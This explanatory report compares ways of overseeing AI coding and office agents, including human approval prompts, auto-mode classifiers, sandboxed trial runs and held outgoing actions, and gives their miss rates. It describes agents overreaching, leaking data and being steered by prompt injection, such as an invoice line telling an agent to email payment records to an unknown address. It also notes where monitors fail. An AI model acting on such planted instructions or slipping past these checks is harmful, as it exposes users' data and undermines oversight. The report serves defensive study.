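In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than an automated classifier did. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for coding sessions in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

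The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Ordinary users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, which suggests they read some of what they approve.

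Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result when it made auto mode the default. The testers weren't risking their own code or customers, so 13.6% may be too low for someone about to email a client.

Reviewers did better when reviewing was their whole job. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv. The user has approved the auditor and the filename looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

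With a conventional prompt, the volunteers stopped 45% of the forbidden requests. They stopped 67.5% when they could also see the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. When they instead read one sentence connecting those facts (that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor), they stopped 75.8%, though the improvement over the log could be due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with this sentence and 16 with the conventional prompt, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (86% instead of 92%). Half of the requests were forbidden, which would keep most people alert. In real work, a user might see hundreds of harmless requests before a forbidden one.

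Letting users set rules in advance might spare them all those prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on a model's review, and the third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as sending information or spending money.

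The standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than having people review every action, and 14.5 points less than the model. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The two differences imply that people who reviewed every action blocked about 6 points more overreach than the model, the opposite of Anthropic's result. That gap may be chance, but it may also arise because 18 prompts are far fewer than a developer sees in a day.

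Attention can fade over months as well as within a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Agents may have improved in that time, but the rise was tied to each reviewer's experience rather than the date, and approvals of human-written code in the same repositories fell.

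A company that responds to a risk by asking for more approvals can therefore increase that risk. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires with each request and found that sending the reviewer every action was less safe than sending only some. The paper did not test this on people, but its result is consistent with the decline that Anthropic measured.

Approval also depends on the agent asking for it. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the agent asked before 91.0% of the actions that required confirmation and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI considered the 91.0% figure an underestimate.

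### Classifiers

A classifier doesn't get tired, but it has to balance the risk of blocking harmless work against the risk of letting disclosures through. Anthropic divided the job into two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and blocks anything doubtful. When it blocks an action, the model checks that action again, this time reasoning before it decides. The March 2026 results show the benefits and drawbacks of the second check.

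| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |
| 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by employees | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |

The synthetic attempts included uploading sensitive data, pushing code to an untrusted repository and putting a password in a web address. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from actions Claude really attempted. It is also the less precise figure, because it is based on only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

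In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, the user had approved something similar earlier, or had made a vague request that could be read as permission. A person could easily make the same mistake about an email, because a request to "update the client on the project" might or might not cover the project's budget.

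Apollo Research, an outside safety company, has since tested auto mode in a pilot by inserting harmful actions into recordings of real coding sessions (*Red-teaming auto mode*, 2026). Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository was public, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. According to Anthropic, the classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

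Apollo Research gives no figures of its own, but it lists questions that the campaign raised, including when to step in. Blocking an agent as soon as it copies a customer list into a draft will stop a lot of legitimate work, but waiting until it publishes the draft leaves only one chance to catch the leak.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the company's latest models without it, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. The same test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, where automatic review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and points out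 that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the approval study.

The least favourable result comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode in April, before Apollo's campaign. The researchers wrote 128 requests that made the goal clear but not how far the agent could go. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because it lets agents edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did see, it still missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous and involved system administration, not mainly disclosures. The results suggest that a classifier does much worse when the user's permission is unclear than when the action is plainly theft.

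OpenAI's version, Auto-review, checks only actions that would leave a restricted area called a sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent then found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. In synthetic tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injection attacks that tried to run code or send data out. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer in some cases and that it offers no guarantee.

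### Running a command before approving it

A classifier that reads only the text of a command may be unable to tell what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a script called check-deps.py. The name suggests that the script checks which other software a program depends on, but it also read a file of passwords and tried to contact outside computers.

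Their system, Caper, runs each command in a copy of the workspace with no network connection and records the command's effects. A second model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. With check-deps.py, Caper recorded the attempt to connect, but no data got out.

On 682 coding tasks designed to elicit harmful actions from an agent, including leaks, Claude Code caused harm in 14.8% of them with its own auto mode and in 10.0% with Caper instead. Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to make a decision, and the sandbox added about half a second for an approved command.

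In the same study, Wu and colleagues tested a system that lets commands run first and leaves the agent to undo any harmful changes. Tasks ended in harm slightly more often with this system than with no approval (21.2% compared with 19.7%). They attribute this to passwords that the agent had already sent and could not recall.

A trial run works well for a script that is not supposed to contact anyone. It is less useful for an email, which is supposed to reach someone, because a trial with the network off would show only that the agent tries to send it.

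### KAIROS and delayed sending

KAIROS, which Hempel and colleagues presented in October 2026, adds a check to output commit and lets the agent keep working while its outgoing messages wait. The agent runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) whose only route to the outside is through a monitor, so a script the agent writes has to pass the same check as an ordinary tool call.

The company first writes a short policy saying which sources it trusts, which data is sensitive and who may receive it. When the agent tries to do something, the monitor proceeds as follows:

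1. It refuses the action if a rule forbids it.
2. It releases the action if the details that steer it, such as the recipient's address, come from a trusted source and the recipient may have the data.
3. It defers everything else.

What happens to a deferred action depends on whether the agent can continue without the real result.

| Action | What happens while KAIROS waits |
|---|---|
| Changing a file | KAIROS makes the change in a copy that only the agent can see |
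| Sending something that needs only a confirmation | KAIROS keeps the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Fetching a page that the agent needs to read | Nothing can wait, so KAIROS gets a decision before the request leaves |

Suppose an employee asks an agent to process a supplier's invoice, and the invoice contains a line telling the agent to email the payment records to an unfamiliar address. KAIROS defers the email because the address came from the invoice, not the employee. The agent receives a reply suggesting that the email was sent and goes on to update a spreadsheet. KAIROS stages that update in a copy. By the end of the task at the latest, a second model reads the employee's request, the held actions and a record of what led to them. It can then release or refuse the email. A person could make this decision instead.

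If the model refuses, KAIROS discards the email and anything that depended on it. It cannot make the agent forget the stand-in reply, so it has to tell the agent that the email never went out. Otherwise the agent might tell the employee it had sent the records.

Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with prompt injection attacks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. It did not measurably reduce the agent's completion of ordinary tasks, which was 85.1% with KAIROS and 82.7% without it. In a strict setting, KAIROS refused everything that it would otherwise have deferred for a second look. The agent then completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks and was no safer, so the second look is worth having.

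KAIROS reduced task completion more on open-ended tasks, where the agent had to work out its next step as it went. Only 1.7% of attacks succeeded, but under attack the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks, compared with 55.5% without protection. Later steps often needed the real result of an action that KAIROS was still holding. When the attacker kept revising its instructions, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, down from 52.4%.

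All of these tests involve an attacker, and the monitor may perform differently on honest mistakes. If an agent picks the wrong John from a trusted address book, the address passes the check on its source. KAIROS would stop the email only if the policy also barred this John from receiving the data.

A simpler version of this works for ordinary email without a virtual machine. An agent that works overnight can leave its messages in an outbox until the morning. Suppose it writes an email giving a client the new prices at 3 a.m., then at 4 a.m. opens a note saying that the client must not see them yet. If the email is still in the outbox, a check that takes the note into account can stop it. The user can also review the drafts together, which takes about 17 minutes for 30 drafts at 33 seconds each. Urgent messages would have to be sent another way.

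### Limits on where data can go

Data-flow tracking labels data and checks the label before the data leaves the system. One proposal for the Model Context Protocol would add such labels. If an agent combines a patient's record and a public price list in a letter, the letter takes the record's stricter label. The software can then use the label, without judging the letter's wording, to block it from being sent to a supplier.

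In CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, one model sees the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. A separate model reads emails and web pages but cannot choose what the agent does next. CaMeL's software runs the program and checks each flow of data against a policy. When Hempel and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, fewer than with KAIROS, but the agent completed 38.0% of ordinary tasks. CaMeL has to write its program before the task begins, so Hempel and colleagues left it out of the open-ended tests.

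FIDES, which Manuel Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published the same year, instead carries labels for trust and confidentiality through the agent's planning. Hempel and colleagues argue that these labels can spread too far. Once the planner has read an untrusted web page, everything it does next inherits the page's label, and the software may block even saving a summary of the page to a local file. KAIROS avoids this by comparing the values in an outgoing action with those it received earlier, but it can miss a value that the agent has rewritten.

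The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built tracks where files come from. A file made from several others inherits the history of them all, so a report.csv made from raw invoices would still count as coming from those invoices. The monitor recognised 89.2% of 120 forbidden actions. With blocking turned on, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor reports missing evidence separately from violations, but the tested version blocked the action in either case.

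A much narrower limit is meant to stop agents from disclosing private data in the web addresses they open. OpenAI lets its agents open an address automatically only if an independent index of the web has already recorded that exact address. The index has no access to users' conversations, so an address in it is unlikely to contain information from one. If the address isn't in the index, the agent looks for another site or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation.

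OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but found it too weak, because a trusted site can forward a visitor somewhere else, and too strict, because people visit far more sites than any list would cover. Checking the exact address doesn't require judging whether the data is sensitive. It will sometimes stop a harmless request, such as one for a page that went up an hour ago, and it protects only against leaks through the address itself, not through text that an agent types into a form.

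### What the error rates mean for 10,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 outgoing actions, 20 of which a check should stop. The expected number that get through is 20 times the check's miss rate. If misses are independent, the chance that none gets through is (1 − miss rate)^20.

| Check and test | Miss rate | Expected releases | Chance of no release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, synthetic exfiltration | 5.7% | 1.1 | 31% |
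| Classifier, real overreaching actions | 17% | 3.4 | 2% |
| Human approval, planted commands | 86.4% | 17.3 | Almost zero |

The rates come from different tests, so the table cannot be used to rank the checks. The testers saw obviously dangerous commands, the synthetic attempts were deliberate thefts, and most of the 52 real actions came from an agent trying too hard to help. The figure of 20 is also invented. Even at the lowest miss rate in the table, the company should expect about one disclosure that it cannot recall. For a 95% chance of no such disclosures, the miss rate would have to be at most about 0.26%.

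The classifier would also stop some of the 9,980 harmless actions. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, that is:

9,980 × 0.004 ≈ 40

It would block 17 to 19 harmful actions, so about two thirds of all blocked actions would be harmless. That is manageable if the agent can find another way to do the task, as it usually does. Using only the fast filter would reduce expected releases from 1.1 to about 0.4 at the synthetic rate, but raise false alarms to about 850.

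Human approval takes far more time. At 16 seconds each, the median with the conventional prompt, reviewing all 10,000 actions would take about 45 hours. Reviewing only the 60 or so actions that the classifier blocked, at 33 seconds each, would take about half an hour. The computing burden is smaller. KAIROS used 17.7% more tokens on ordinary tasks, while the CaMeL paper reports nearly three times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

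Letting users overrule the classifier could correct its false alarms, which make up most of its blocks, but could also release many of the harmful actions it catches. In Anthropic's study, testers had approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If users approved actions at the same rate when asked to confirm a block, they would release about 16 of the 19 harmful actions that the classifier had caught. They would probably be more careful with 60 prompts than with 10,000, especially if each one explained the danger, but nobody in the study saw such a prompt.

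Having a person review the commands that the classifier allowed would not have helped much either. The testers refused only six of those 116 commands, which would have raised the share of all commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### Not giving the agent the data

An agent cannot disclose something it never had. If the company in the last example kept unneeded files away from its agents, and this reduced the 20 harmful actions to five, the expected releases at a 17% miss rate would fall from 3.4 to 0.85. To get the same result with all 20 harmful actions, a classifier would have to miss only about 4% of them. Removing the data also causes no false alarms, and it prevents mistakes that no check would recognise.

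For the diagnostic file, a tool that exported only the crash records would have kept the database key, the customer's illness and the merger date from the agent, so the employee would not have had to notice any of them in an approval prompt.

OpenAI took this approach when it released ChatGPT agent. It turned off the agent's memory of earlier conversations so that an attacker could not extract anything from it. It also restricted what the agent could download through its command line. Willison has come to a similar view and wants to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

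The disadvantage of limiting agents' access is that their work requires it. An agent without memory has to ask for the same preferences every time, and one that answers customers' emails has to read them. A company can still give an agent one customer's record at a time instead of the whole database, or have one agent read private files without a network connection while another searches the web. But someone has to decide in advance what each task needs, and for a request like "sort out my inbox", the user may not know until the agent has read the inbox.
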